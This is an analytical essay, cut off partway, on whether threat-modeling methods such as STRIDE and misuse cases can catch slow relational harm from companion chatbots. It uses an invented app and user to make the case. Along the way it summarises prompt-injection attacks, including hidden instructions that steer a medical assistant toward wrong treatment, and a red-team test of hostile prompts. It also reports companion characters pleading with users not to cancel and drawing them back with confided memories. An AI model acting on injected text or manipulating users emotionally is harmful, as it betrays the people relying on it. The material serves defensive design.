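# Threat modeling for harms that build up in relationships: what carries over from software security to conversational AI

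## What threat modeling does, and what makes a harm relational

Threat modeling is a structured way to ask, before release, what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Software companies began using it in the late 1990s, mostly to find ways an intruder might break into a product, read other people's data or knock a service offline. A chatbot sold as a friend or romantic partner might harm someone without any break-in. For example, a person might talk to it every night and find it comforting, but some months later be sleeping less, spending more and seeing fewer people. Whether threat modeling can catch this kind of harm before the product is built depends on how the method works and what distinguishes the harm.

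### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, reduces threat modeling to four questions, whose wording developed between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he asks people not to rephrase them, because he chose each word for a reason.

A team begins with "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a drawing. Shostack avoids the word "building" because it invites the team to revisit everything it has already made, where changes cost most. The second question is "What can go wrong?" He words it plainly so that an executive who doesn't know security terms can answer it and nobody gets stuck on what counts as a threat. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" The team can reduce a risk, remove it, pass it to somebody else, or accept it and know why. The last question, "Did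 we do a good job?", covers both results and effort, and Shostack would also ask the participants whether they would do it again.

Asking early helps because a team that finds a problem late has fewer ways to fix it, and those fixes cost more.

The four questions are not specific to computers, attackers or single events, and Shostack applies them to crossing a busy street. They apply just as easily to a lonely person and a chatbot, so if something fails to carry over, the problem is more likely to be in the tools that security people use to answer them: the drawing, and the list of prompts that helps with "What can go wrong?"

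### The drawing and the six letters

The drawing is usually a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between a system's processes, its stores and outside parties. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues use five symbols in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for developers using Microsoft's tools. A circle is a process, meaning a running program. Two parallel lines are a store, such as a file or a database, and an arrow is data in motion. A rectangle is an "interactor", a person or outside service at the edge of the system. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parties with different privileges. For example, a bank's server sits on one side of a trust boundary and the customer's phone on the other. The bank's engineers cannot assume that a message comes from the bank's own app, because whoever holds the phone can run any software on it. Trust in this sense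 is always for some purpose. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a dentist, whom people trust with their teeth but probably don't want changing their spark plugs.

An analyst can only look for threats to and from what is in the diagram, so leaving someone out means missing the threats that involve them. In Hernan and colleagues' worked example, a company wants to collect accounting files from its sales staff and produce weekly reports on a central server. The initial diagram shows data going into an analysis database but nobody reading it, because the customer had not mentioned a reader. Hernan and colleagues add the reader for this reason, though a designer might call that part out of scope.

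The team then goes through the drawing and, for each element, considers six types of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Each threat is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) illustrates all six with a single example, a web discussion forum.

| Threat | Property that fails | What it looks like on a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in with a stolen password and posts as another member |
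| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder rewrites old posts in the database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A member posts abuse, then denies it, and no record ties the post to the account |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Members' private email addresses leak |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk traffic takes the site down |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary member gains a moderator's power to delete posts |

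Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, set out STRIDE on 1 April 1999 in an internal company journal. People outside Microsoft could not read the paper for more than a decade. STRIDE gave product teams a way to search for threats. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, it was new because it structured that search. Shostack contrasts it with a paper on smart-card security that he wrote with Bruce Schneier around the same time, in which the experts thought hard about the problem and shared their results.

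*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that has an undesirable effect on system resources such as files, registry keys and data on the wire. A threat can therefore be unintentional, but it must harm the system. Near the end of the paper, Kohnfelder and Garg also describe "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted supplier ("such as Microsoft") violates its own user's privacy, on purpose or by accident. They thus recognized that a vendor could cause harm, but they had only privacy in mind and placed trust abuse outside the six STRIDE categories, among problems that software cannot fully address.

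The way Hernan and colleagues match the STRIDE prompts to diagram symbols also leaves out what the system does to the user. Processes get all six prompts, while stores and flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Interactors, which include the human user, get only spoofing and repudiation: somebody might impersonate the user, or the user might deny having done something. This omission is reasonable in a method for protecting sales databases, but it means a team could honestly complete every cell of the chart for a companion chatbot without having to ask how the user is doing.

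Two related tools describe threats as stories. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) proposed the abuse case, which describes an interaction between a system and its actors that results in harm. The other tool, the misuse case, builds on the use case, an account of how someone uses a system to get something done. As defined in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (Sindre and Opdahl), a misuse case is a use case written from the side of someone who wants the system to do harm, and it includes the steps and the countermeasures.

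### Transactional harm and relational harm

McDermott and Fox explain the ordinary use case with a cash machine. A customer puts in a card, types a number, reads a balance and takes the card back, and the machine returns to its ready state. They call this a complete transaction. If a thief does the same with a stolen card and withdraws money, the harm happens within that sequence, and an investigator can locate it there. Harm that can be located in one request, output or action is transactional harm. Many AI harms are transactional, such as a chatbot's reply that gives instructions for self-harm, and most current safety testing of language models looks for them by scoring replies one at a time.

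Relational harm arises within or through a continuing relationship and may not be visible in any single exchange. It unfolds over time, each step may be acceptable by itself, and the person harmed takes part willingly. No one of these features is enough to make a harm relational. For example, a slow leak of customer records can go on for months without the customers taking part, and the victim of a confidence trick hands over money willingly but on one identifiable occasion. Harm with all three features is hard to analyze because it leaves no event, visible fault or complaint, which are the usual places to start.

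Coercive control is the human example with the most careful legal description. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England and Wales to engage repeatedly or continuously in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative, if the behaviour has a serious effect on them and the offender knows, or ought to know, that it will. For example, a man asks his partner to say when she will be home. Later he finds fault with her friends, then takes over the bank account, saying it is in her best interests, and rewards her with gifts when she goes along with it. The Crown Prosecution Service warns prosecutors in *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* that much of this "might seem innocent" if they look at each incident in isolation, so they have to consider the cumulative impact.

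The law had to treat the pattern itself as the offence. Under the government's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), one occasion can never amount to the offence, and two occasions ten years apart probably would not either, but incidents that recur on birthdays and anniversaries can. Police officers who answer a call about an assault have to look beyond it for a pattern. According to the CPS, prosecutors who decided not to charge an incident may still use it later as evidence of coercive control, because that is a different offence and needs proof of a wider pattern. Engineers who triage bug reports might consider the same point, since an incident that was rightly closed on its own can matter later as part of a series.

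"Takes part willingly" describes what an observer sees (and what a log file would show), but it leaves open how free the choice was. The CPS tells prosecutors that victims can look as if they are colluding or consenting, and that this may be better understood as a way of coping with the abuse or lowering the risk to themselves and their children. According to the statutory guidance, the behaviour may also build so gradually that victims do not realise it is abuse.

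The AI example is dependence on a chatbot. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary emotional reliance, which they do not regard as a problem in itself, from emotional overreliance, which is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. They treat relational harm separately, as what happens to the person as a result. In their example, one supportive reply to someone who has had a bad day may be appropriate, but a long run of replies that only encourage the person to withdraw from other people can deepen the dependence.

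The study used conversations that 110 adults had donated from two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. It excluded transcripts that were pure role-play, and annotators coded the remaining 114 turn by turn. Behaviours relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so a reviewer sampling user messages at random would find no such behaviour in about nine out of ten. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of transcripts.

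These figures are easy to over-read. The most widespread behaviour on the list was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion with experiences of its own, and one user received that code for asking to hear about the chatbot's "life as a spy". The code for emotional dependence applied to 16 of the 114 transcripts. Five transcripts held about 60% of all the coded turns, so most people showed only a little of this behaviour. The short time spans are a bigger limitation. Among the 63 participants whose exports had usable dates, the median history covered a few hours and two sessions, although some very long histories raised the average to 92 days. The study is good evidence that warning signs are scattered among unremarkable messages, but much weaker evidence about how dependence grows over months, which is what matters most here.

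As in coercive control, harm from a chatbot builds up gradually through steps that look innocent. But nobody threatens the user, who comes back willingly and may have good reasons to; some users credit companions with easing loneliness or even suicidal thoughts. This makes it harder to tell whether harm has occurred. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable test, which counts a companion as harmful if the person is worse off overall than in at least one of two alternatives: having no companion, or having a more responsibly designed one. By that test, a chatbot that leaves someone better off than solitude would have can still do harm, if a better design would have helped them more. The definition suits threat modeling, which is supposed to produce a better design.

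The other difference is that coercive control has a perpetrator who wants power over the victim. When the other party is software run by a company, it is far from obvious who or what fills that role.

### A companion chatbot and one user

Companion services have enough users to make the question practical. According to the October update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), some report tens of millions of active users, and emotional dependence is among the suggested risks, though the evidence on these risks remains thin. Applying every method to the same invented product helps keep the comparison between them fair.

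The product is a phone app with one persistent character, which the user names and customises. The character has a long-term memory, and the app sends push notifications. On the free tier, the character can draw on only the past week. Paying subscribers get the full memory, voice calls and longer conversations.

| Part | What it does | Data in and out |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Shows the character and the chat | Sends the user's messages; receives replies and notifications |
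| Conversation server | Adds the character's description and relevant memories to each message | Reads the memory store; exchanges text with the language model |
| Large language model (LLM) | Writes the character's replies; an outside supplier runs it | Receives the assembled text; returns a reply |
| Memory store | Keeps facts and summaries from past sessions: names, routines, worries | Takes in a summary after each session; supplies memories for replies and notifications |
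| Notification service | Picks the time and wording of each push message | Reads the memory store and usage records; sends to the phone |
| Billing | Tracks who subscribes | Receives payment records from the app store; sets the user's tier |
| Usage records | Log session length, return visits, renewals and cancellations | Collect from every other part; supply the product team |

On a data-flow diagram, the user is a rectangle at one edge, and the model supplier and the app store are rectangles at another. Trust boundaries separate the phone from the company's servers, and those servers from the two outside firms. The arrow from the memory store to the notification service crosses no boundary, because both are on the company's side. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar flow in their sales example and advise spending less effort on it than on one exposed to the internet. That is sound advice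 for keeping out intruders. But this flow may be the most important one for the user, because it lets the app use what they confided one night to draw them back the next.

For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through the five most widely used companion apps they could identify, from sign-up to cancellation. All five nudged the user to come back regularly, by rewarding daily log-ins, sending unprompted notifications or having the character express worry at an absence. All five sold in-app currency. One told its user that it was creating memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the user tapped to see them. When the researchers wrote that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, one character replied that it valued the friendship and asked them not to go. The walk-throughs were short and covered a new user's early experience, so they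 document what the designs contain but cannot show how six months of use affects people.

The company earns its money from subscriptions, and people renew what they keep using, so its product team tracks return visits and tries whatever raises them. This can harm users even if nobody on the team wishes them ill. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and badly chosen targets, such as engagement, among the causes of harmful traits in companions. They cite XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users that was explicitly optimised for engagement. They also observe that a relationship with a companion has no natural endpoint. The company has no financial reason to create one.

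The user is an adult who lives alone, has recently moved to a new city, and opens the app every night for six months. In the early weeks he talks for half an hour before bed and sleeps better for it. In the second month the app tells him that older memories are available to subscribers, and he subscribes so that the character will remember his father's illness. By the third month the app sends a notification at about ten each evening, when he usually responds, asking about whatever was troubling him the night before. In the fourth month he mentions that he skipped a regular evening with colleagues, and the character replies that a quiet night in sounds like just what he needs. By the sixth month he talks for two hours a night, is tired at work, and has stopped returning his sister's calls. When he writes that he may cancel, the character says it would miss him, and he doesn't cancel.

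That makes roughly 180 conversations, and a reviewer could read almost any of them and find the software's replies kind and attentive. Every message went to the right server, every payment was authorised, and no outsider saw anything.

The example also shows why the carpenter's rule matters more here than in ordinary software, since a late fix can hurt the user as well as cost the company money. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, describes how repeated use leads users to expect that the shared past will still be there next time, so an interruption or a memory failure carries emotional weight. Nguyen and colleagues describe the closure of Soulmate, a companion app whose users spoke of losing a relationship and in some cases reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. A company that discovers in month six that its memory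 feature feeds dependence cannot just switch the feature off, and would have had far more freedom to change it before the first user signed up.

### Four views on how to proceed

Researchers and practitioners disagree about which part of the method to change. Some would extend the list of threats. Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026) supplies eight STRIDE-like prompts for products that contain an LLM, including one for over-reliance. Others would write the harm as a story, as in a misuse case, so that the analysis examines the slow sequence of steps. Turk and colleagues would change the adversary. They replace the skilled intruder with an abuser who may use the technology as intended, and they look for threats to users rather than the threats to systems that STRIDE covers. Others would start from the relationship itself. Knox and colleagues take a trait such as the missing endpoint and trace it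 back to its causes and forward to the harm it might do, without using a data-flow diagram.

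## The view that security checklists can be extended to LLM products

One view is that a company that already threat-models its software should keep its process when it builds a product on a large language model, and add any threats the model introduces. The company already has a diagram, a regular meeting, and engineers who know what the six STRIDE prompts mean. Much of the security writing on LLM products takes this view. The case for it is stronger than it may seem to someone who worries more about users' loneliness than about stolen passwords.

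### Why keep the method

A method helps a product team find problems only if the team uses it, and a team with a release date will seldom stop to learn a new one. Shostack rates PHANTOM-B, his list of eight prompts for LLM products, as low effort to learn and to use. He rates MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems, as high effort on both. He is rating his own method, but eight short prompts are bound to be quicker to learn than a catalogue.

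The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its "Top 10" lists of software risks, has a similar concern. Its *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against AI systems that act on their own, accepts that STRIDE "must be expanded or mapped" to cover AI. But it warns that elaborate methodologies can put newcomers off, and it does not use one.

The existing lists also have readers. According to OWASP (2026), people downloaded its latest list of risks for LLM applications more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. An entry in that list on the effects of using a product every night would probably reach more developers than a new method in an academic journal.

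One objection is that STRIDE has no heading for emotional dependence. Shostack's answer to this kind of complaint is that he means PHANTOM-B to supply "prompts, rather than categories". A team starts from a general threat and looks for instances in its product, and it may find one that fits under no heading. For example, an engineer might read "denial of service", think first of junk traffic, and then wonder what would happen to an attached user if the company shut the service down. The list has then helped the engineer find the problem, whichever category the engineer assigns it to.

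A team can also keep its existing methods. Shostack thinks ordinary data-flow diagrams can show an LLM and its connections without new symbols. He would apply STRIDE to the whole system and PHANTOM-B to the LLM part, and he compares PHANTOM-B to a fixed-length camera lens that a photographer fits for one kind of picture. If slow harms need their own prompts, a team could presumably add another specialized list.

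Extending a security checklist to an LLM product takes little work, and several groups have published STRIDE models of such products. Readers can use these models to see which threats the checklist's prompts brought to mind.

### What the published STRIDE models contain

The most instructive example is Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, which models an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors in ordinary language and can draw on the patient's records. A question goes from a web application to an orchestrator, which fetches the patient's data and calls outside services such as a translator or a medical knowledge base. The LLM helps plan these steps and writes the response. The paper's diagram of the system has five outside parties, thirty-three data flows, seven processes and four data stores.

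Nagaraja and Bahsi apply STRIDE to each element separately, and the threats they consider depend on the type of element, so they first had to decide what type an LLM is. An LLM could be classed as a data store, in which case they would have considered tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service. They drew it as a process instead, which added spoofing and elevation of privilege. Under spoofing, they found that an attacker might impersonate the component that sends the model its prompts. Under elevation of privilege, they found that weak access controls might let someone alter the model's settings or reach patient data through it.

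Nagaraja and Bahsi assign only spoofing and repudiation to the user, whether patient or doctor, as in Hernan and colleagues' chart. They list stolen passwords and infected computers under spoofing, and missing audit trails and shared accounts under repudiation, which could make it impossible to tell who issued a prescription. A hospital should worry about all of these, but the analysis of this element covers what someone might do while posing as the patient and omits how the assistant's answers might affect the patient.

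They then draw eight trust boundaries, around the user, the healthcare platform, the external resources, the orchestrator, the LLM, the outside repository that supplies new model versions, the components that manage the model, and the logs. Components inside a boundary trust one another, and the analysis mostly does not examine them, but it treats every flow that crosses a boundary as suspect. At the user's boundary, they assume that the web application does not trust what the user sends. This boundary protects the system from the user, as trust boundaries normally do. A companion app would need at least one that protects the user from the system.

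The threats fall into three families. Conventional threats include eavesdropping and flooding a server with traffic. Adversarial threats target the machine-learning model, for example by copying it or recovering its training data. Conversational threats are attacks that arrive through text, rather than harms that build up in a relationship. The main one is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in material it reads. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in the medical knowledge base that causes the assistant to recommend the wrong treatment.

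Going through the diagram element by element helps a company see who should make each repair. Prompt injection came up twice. On the flow from the user to the web application, security staff could filter the incoming text, and at the LLM, data scientists could train the model to reject improper prompts. Nagaraja and Bahsi remark that these teams often work separately. Anyone who wants to replace the diagram with something more humane should keep this advantage in mind.

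They based their catalogue of attacks on MITRE ATLAS and added threats from an earlier OWASP list. They left out that list's Overreliance entry because they were not studying the model's factual errors and assumed "the LLM outputs to be trustworthy". This is a legitimate way to keep a study manageable, but it removes the only entry on the list whose name refers to something the user does.

Two follow-up papers do take the patient's health into account. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways to reach an attacker's goal, and rates impact on a scale that ends at life-threatening harm. The three goals are to interfere with medical procedures, leak health records and disrupt access. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) adds defences to the trees and uses a connector for steps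 that have to happen in a fixed order. Security notation can evidently represent a sequence, but every one of these trees has an attacker's goal at its root. A patient who gradually stops seeing a doctor because the assistant is easier to talk to would therefore not appear on any of them.

A much wider survey has the same gap. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works that proposed attacks or defences and compiled 52 threats, grouped by whether the attacker steals data, corrupts the system or disrupts it. They also rewrote the six STRIDE definitions for LLMs. All six begin with the word "Adversary", although Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat included accidents.

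Moia and colleagues partly account for time by marking sixteen of the 52 threats as needing several turns of conversation, such as attempts to draw out memorized training data. In these threats, however, an attacker gradually overcomes the model's resistance. One of their four worked scenarios is a chatbot on the user's own device, and its nine risks include malware, a stolen access key and exhausted processing capacity. They say that a chatbot's user fully controls what the model receives, but the companion app's server adds the character's description and a selection of memories to every message.

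*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) is the most direct attempt to adapt the STRIDE letters, and it gives each one a new meaning for AI systems. Spoofing becomes a fake service that poses as a trusted model and collects people's prompts, and tampering becomes poisoning training data. Elevation of privilege becomes getting past a model's safety guardrails, on the grounds that someone who does so has gained a power the designers withheld. This sets a useful precedent for extending the letters further.

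To test the framework, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote fifty hostile prompts and ran each three times. An attack succeeded if the model strayed from its task, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. The success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they cleaned up the retrieved documents and marked them off from the model's instructions. The study shows that the repairs worked on this chatbot, but with one sandbox test and no rival method for comparison, it provides little evidence about whether the new letters helped to find the problem. It also scored only single responses. The paper mentions "social engineering of end users" as one way in through the interface, but the six new definitions don't include it.

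None of these models lists a harm that a user suffers from prolonged use. How much this counts against the view is debatable. Moia and colleagues put safety and ethics outside their scope, and users are unlikely to become romantically attached to a hospital assistant. No team here tried to find slow harm with STRIDE and failed. But the models do show what the method produces when a team applies it in its usual way, and the argument for keeping the method was largely that teams are used to it.

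### Lists that make room for people

Some recent security lists cover human factors, and several include overreliance as a risk. In these lists, overreliance means something much narrower than the emotional overreliance that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

Shostack defines over-reliance as accepting a model's results because doing so is cheap and easy, or because it blurs who is responsible. He imagines a company publishing an ungrammatical press release or shipping untested code. He also describes a real case in which a student in one of his courses called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

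In February 2026, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gave product teams similar advice. It classes overreliance as a form of accidental misuse, where nobody intends harm, which is an advance on the published STRIDE models. It defines overreliance as what happens when users "accept incorrect or incomplete AI outputs", typically because the design makes errors hard to spot. Two related patterns are overestimating the system's intelligence and using its outputs for unintended purposes.

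SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list in this order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), weak points in the supply chain, poisoned data or models, runaway use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical codes that a system uses to look up text, and careless handling of the model's output. The list has no entry named Overreliance, and misinformation is the entry closest to the person using the product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation is defined as a model producing incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action.

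All these definitions require a faulty output and somebody who fails to catch it, and the recommended remedies follow from that. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a companion page of design patterns, recommends signaling uncertainty and adding guardrails against overreliance in high-stakes decision support. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and checking claims before acting on them. But when the user skips an evening with his colleagues and the character tells him that a quiet night in sounds like just what he needs, there is no authoritative source on what he needs that night. The remark may even be true, and a note that the chatbot can make mistakes would not change how he takes it.

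Anthropomorphization, or treating a machine as if it were human, looks more promising. It is the A in PHANTOM-B, and Shostack has the team ask, "Are we anthropomorphizing?" He is mostly thinking of the builders, who may expect a model to feel guilt, or to obey "do not do X" as a person would, and then rely on this as if it were a control. But he also notes that chatbots call themselves "I", that people focus on the human-seeming answer rather than the small print beneath it, and that the designers know this.

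A team building a companion app would have to answer his question with "Yes, that's the product". That answer would be uncomfortable to write in a threat model, and it might start a useful discussion. But it would not settle much, because many of the users Nguyen and colleagues studied treated the chatbot as a companion, mostly with few other signs of trouble. The team would still need a way to tell harmless pretending from the kind that keeps a person at home.

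Shostack's list does touch on the gravest outcome, suicide. Under hallucination, his heading for outputs that conflict with fact or common sense, he mentions chatbots that encourage it. But he treats this harm to the user as the result of a single reply, a kind of failure that existing safety tests can look for.

Microsoft advises teams to begin with the assets they want to protect, and names user safety and user trust alongside data and instructions. It adds that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets like trust, although failures there do the most lasting damage. This is good advice for a medical assistant or a search tool, but it could mislead a team building a companion. An asset is something a company tries not to lose, and the user in the example trusts the character more in the sixth month than in the first, so the team would conclude that the product is doing well.

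User safety is a better starting point. Microsoft says it matters especially when a system produces guidance that may influence what people do, and on a generous reading that includes the remark about a quiet night in. Some of the practical instructions also carry over better than the definitions. Teams should study how people actually use the system, decide early what it must never do, and rethink any feature they cannot defend without unacceptable harm to the people it affects. A companion company following these instructions might decide, for example, that its character must never plead with someone who wants to cancel.

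OWASP's December 2025 list for agentic applications has an entry with an even more suggestive title, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". OWASP (2025) illustrates it with confident, polished explanations that "misled human operators into approving harmful actions". In this example, the human is a supervisor, and the harm comes from what the agent does once the supervisor approves. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry more broadly, as the use of people's over-trust to manipulate them or extract sensitive data. That wording could plausibly cover a character that tells a customer who is about to cancel that it would miss them, or a notification that draws on a user's worry from the night before. This entry is the nearest match in any of these lists, but a team applying it would have to recognise that its own company could be exploiting the trust.

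The same list shows that security people can think about delayed effects. Its entry on memory poisoning, in which someone plants false material in an agent's memory, describes how the agent's behaviour changed "long after the initial interaction". The list has no similar entry for the memories that an honest product keeps about a person, or for how months of well-chosen reminders affect that person's behaviour.

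The checklists do account for the person using the product, but most define failure as that person accepting one wrong output or approving one bad action. This definition suits the office products the lists were written for, where a person typically brings the model a task and leaves with a result that somebody can check. But a person using a companion product brings no task, and there may be no result to check.

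OWASP could add an entry, and its new method of ranking risks gives some idea of how easily it might be accepted. For the 2026 edition, the project tested its members' votes against a record of past incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. According to Cyber Security News, the vote counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

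A vulnerability database records flaws in software, so it would have no entry for a companion app that worked as designed. The harm database is more open and could include a case that reached the newspapers. PyPI's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a community collection that maps incidents onto the OWASP lists, may not be the data behind the ranking, but it gives an idea of what the field regards as an incident. It accepts real-world exploitation, breaches and misuse, disclosed vulnerabilities, demonstrated attacks and reproducible test findings, each with a public source. It leaves out harms that are only a matter of bias or fairness, unless they involve a security element such as stolen data or a compromised account. Six months of worsening sleep would be hard to enter under any of these headings.

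OWASP recognizes that incident counts can mislead. Prompt injection remains first on its list, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the project's explanation is that teams defend against it so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. Relational harm could also be undercounted, because there is often no event to report. Prompt injection, however, has hundreds of practitioners who already consider it a serious risk and vote for it. A risk with few recorded incidents and few advocates among security engineers can't get onto the list through either data or votes.

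### STRIDE on the companion chatbot

The fairest way to judge this view is to apply the method twice to the hypothetical app and the person who has used it for six months. The first analysis uses the ordinary meanings of the six threats. The second uses the boldest reading, in which the user's mind is part of the system and the threats can happen to him.

Both parts of this extension have precedents. Nagaraja and Bahsi changed which questions applied to the LLM by drawing it as a process rather than a data store. If a team drew the user as a process rather than an outside party, all six STRIDE prompts would apply to him instead of two. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz have already given the STRIDE letters new meanings.

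| Prompt | Ordinary reading | Stretched reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A copycat app takes the character's name and collects what he confides | The character passes for a friend with feelings, and says it would miss him |
| Tampering | An intruder plants a false memory in the memory store | His beliefs change, and staying in comes to seem like what he needs |
| Repudiation | No record ties a notification to the memory behind it | The company points to six months of free choices and denies any part in the result |
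| Information disclosure | The memory store leaks, and strangers read about his father's illness | The notification service learns what he confided and uses it to bring him back |
| Denial of service | An outage cuts him off from the character | The app takes up time he would have spent asleep or with other people |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker takes over an administrator's account and can open any user's memories | The character gains a say in his evenings and his spending that he never knowingly gave it |

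The ordinary column is useful without any reinterpretation. The memory store may be the most sensitive thing the company owns, and a leak could hurt this man badly. Repudiation is unexpectedly useful, because keeping a record of which memory led to which notification lets somebody later reconstruct how the app drew him back each evening. Without that record, the pattern may be impossible to prove. The denial-of-service prompt can lead a team to think about the app shutting down, which matters a great deal given what Soulmate's users went through.

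An engineer using the method well might also ask why the notification service can read the memory store at all. Under the old security rule of least privilege, each component should have only the access it needs. A service that could read only the time of his last visit could still send a reminder, but not one that asked about his father. This restriction would remove one of the strongest hooks in the product, and any security team would know how to implement it.

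It is hard to get an engineer to examine the flow between what the user has confided and the parts of the system that exist to keep him paying, because it crosses no trust boundary and, by Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule, would mostly escape analysis. A team would have to draw a new boundary between the two. The notation allows this, since the two sides could have different privileges. Microsoft already treats the assembly of prompts and memory as a primary security boundary, because storing and reusing context is where "trust assumptions quietly accumulate". Redrawing the boundary is probably the most useful thing this view offers a companion company, since it takes little effort and applies the security concept literally.

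It would still leave out the kind reply about a quiet night in and the slow growth from half an hour to two hours. The stretched column covers both. It includes the user in the drawing, and each entry corresponds to something that happens to him. It may also interest engineers who would ignore a discussion of loneliness but will take "information disclosure" seriously. The entry for that prompt is hardly a stretch, because he told one character about his father and a marketing function received the information.

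The other entries are weaker. An engineer can check for tampering in a database by comparing it with an earlier copy and finding out whether the person who changed it had permission, but the user's beliefs have no authorised version. Any good conversation changes them, and in the early weeks the talk before bed left him calmer and sleeping better. A team that counted every change of mind as tampering would flag this help along with the harm. To tell them apart, it would need a standard for what is good for him, such as Knox and colleagues' comparison with a more responsibly designed companion, and STRIDE doesn't include one. Elevation of privilege has the same problem, because he gave the character its influence himself, a little each night, and it never exceeded a permission.

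Stretching the category also breaks the link between a threat and its remedy. In ordinary use, an engineer who knows which property has failed knows roughly what to install: better log-ins for authentication, checks on who has changed the data for integrity, and spare capacity for availability. No such tools exist for a man's opinion of his own evenings. The company could limit late-night sessions or drop the line about missing him, and perhaps it should, but it would get those ideas by thinking about the relationship, with very little help from the word "tampering".

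The table also relies on some hindsight. The right-hand column was easy to fill because the story of the six months already existed, and its events only needed labeling with the letters. A team doing this before release would have only a diagram and six words to work from. The table has no dates, so an entry would look the same whether it described the first week or the sixth month.

If the lists are prompts, a team could extend them more simply by leaving the six letters alone and adding a plain question, such as "What happens to someone who uses this every night for half a year?" Adding the question would take no more work than stretching the meaning of a letter, and a product manager could understand it without a briefing. Turk and colleagues did something similar when they wrote a separate list, HARMS, for threats to people.

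Whether a security checklist would work for LLM products depends on what the engineers using it already know. "Tampering" is a useful heading because a security engineer has seen dozens of cases and can picture another. Shostack compares the headings in PHANTOM-B to genres of music, which help a listener make sense of each new song. The comparison assumes that the listener has already heard a few songs. Most engineers have no such examples of a friendship that goes wrong over six months, so somebody would need to write a few out for them, step by step.

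## The view that slow harm can be written as a misuse case

Security engineers already have two formats for writing out such examples, the abuse case and the misuse case. On this view, a team should write up the man's six months in one of these formats before it builds the app, and design the app to prevent that harm.

### Whether one abuse case can last six months

McDermott and Fox designed abuse cases for developers who had little security training and found mathematical security models hard to follow. An abuse case specifies "a type of complete interaction between a system and one or more actors" that harms the system, an actor or another stakeholder. This definition covers harm to users, because a user is an actor.

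An ordinary use case, like the cash machine one, is complete when it forms one coherent transaction, which six months of evening conversations would not. McDermott and Fox consider an abuse case complete only when actual harm has resulted, so one could span months. In their example, a system reveals a secret encryption key to the wrong person. This isn't yet an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read a message or alter any data. It becomes one if the story continues until somebody posts the key on a public website.

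By this test, the six months form a single abuse case, though most of the evenings would not qualify on their own. A team that ended the case at the remark about a quiet night in would have to extend it until it could state the resulting harm. McDermott and Fox set no limit on how long an abuse case can last. Their most capable attacker, a professional working for an organization, may spend up to 90 days preparing and carrying out a breach.

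Other parts of the method fit this case less well. McDermott and Fox treat an abuse case as a family of transactions and sometimes draw it as a tree, in which each branch is another way to do the same harm. For example, an intruder might read a teaching laboratory's exercises through its file manager or through its debugger. The man's 180 conversations are successive parts of one story, not alternatives, so they can't be drawn as branches. McDermott and Fox also want each case to describe the smallest abuse of privilege that would do the harm. The harm in the companion app requires no abuse of privilege, since every component does only what it has permission to do.

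### The misuse case template

Sindre and Opdahl proposed misuse cases in 2000. They put ordinary use cases and misuse cases on one diagram, with the misuse cases in inverted colours, so that a team can see which features each misuse relies on. The details go in a written template. In their main example, a crook obtains a password by reading messages on a compromised network.

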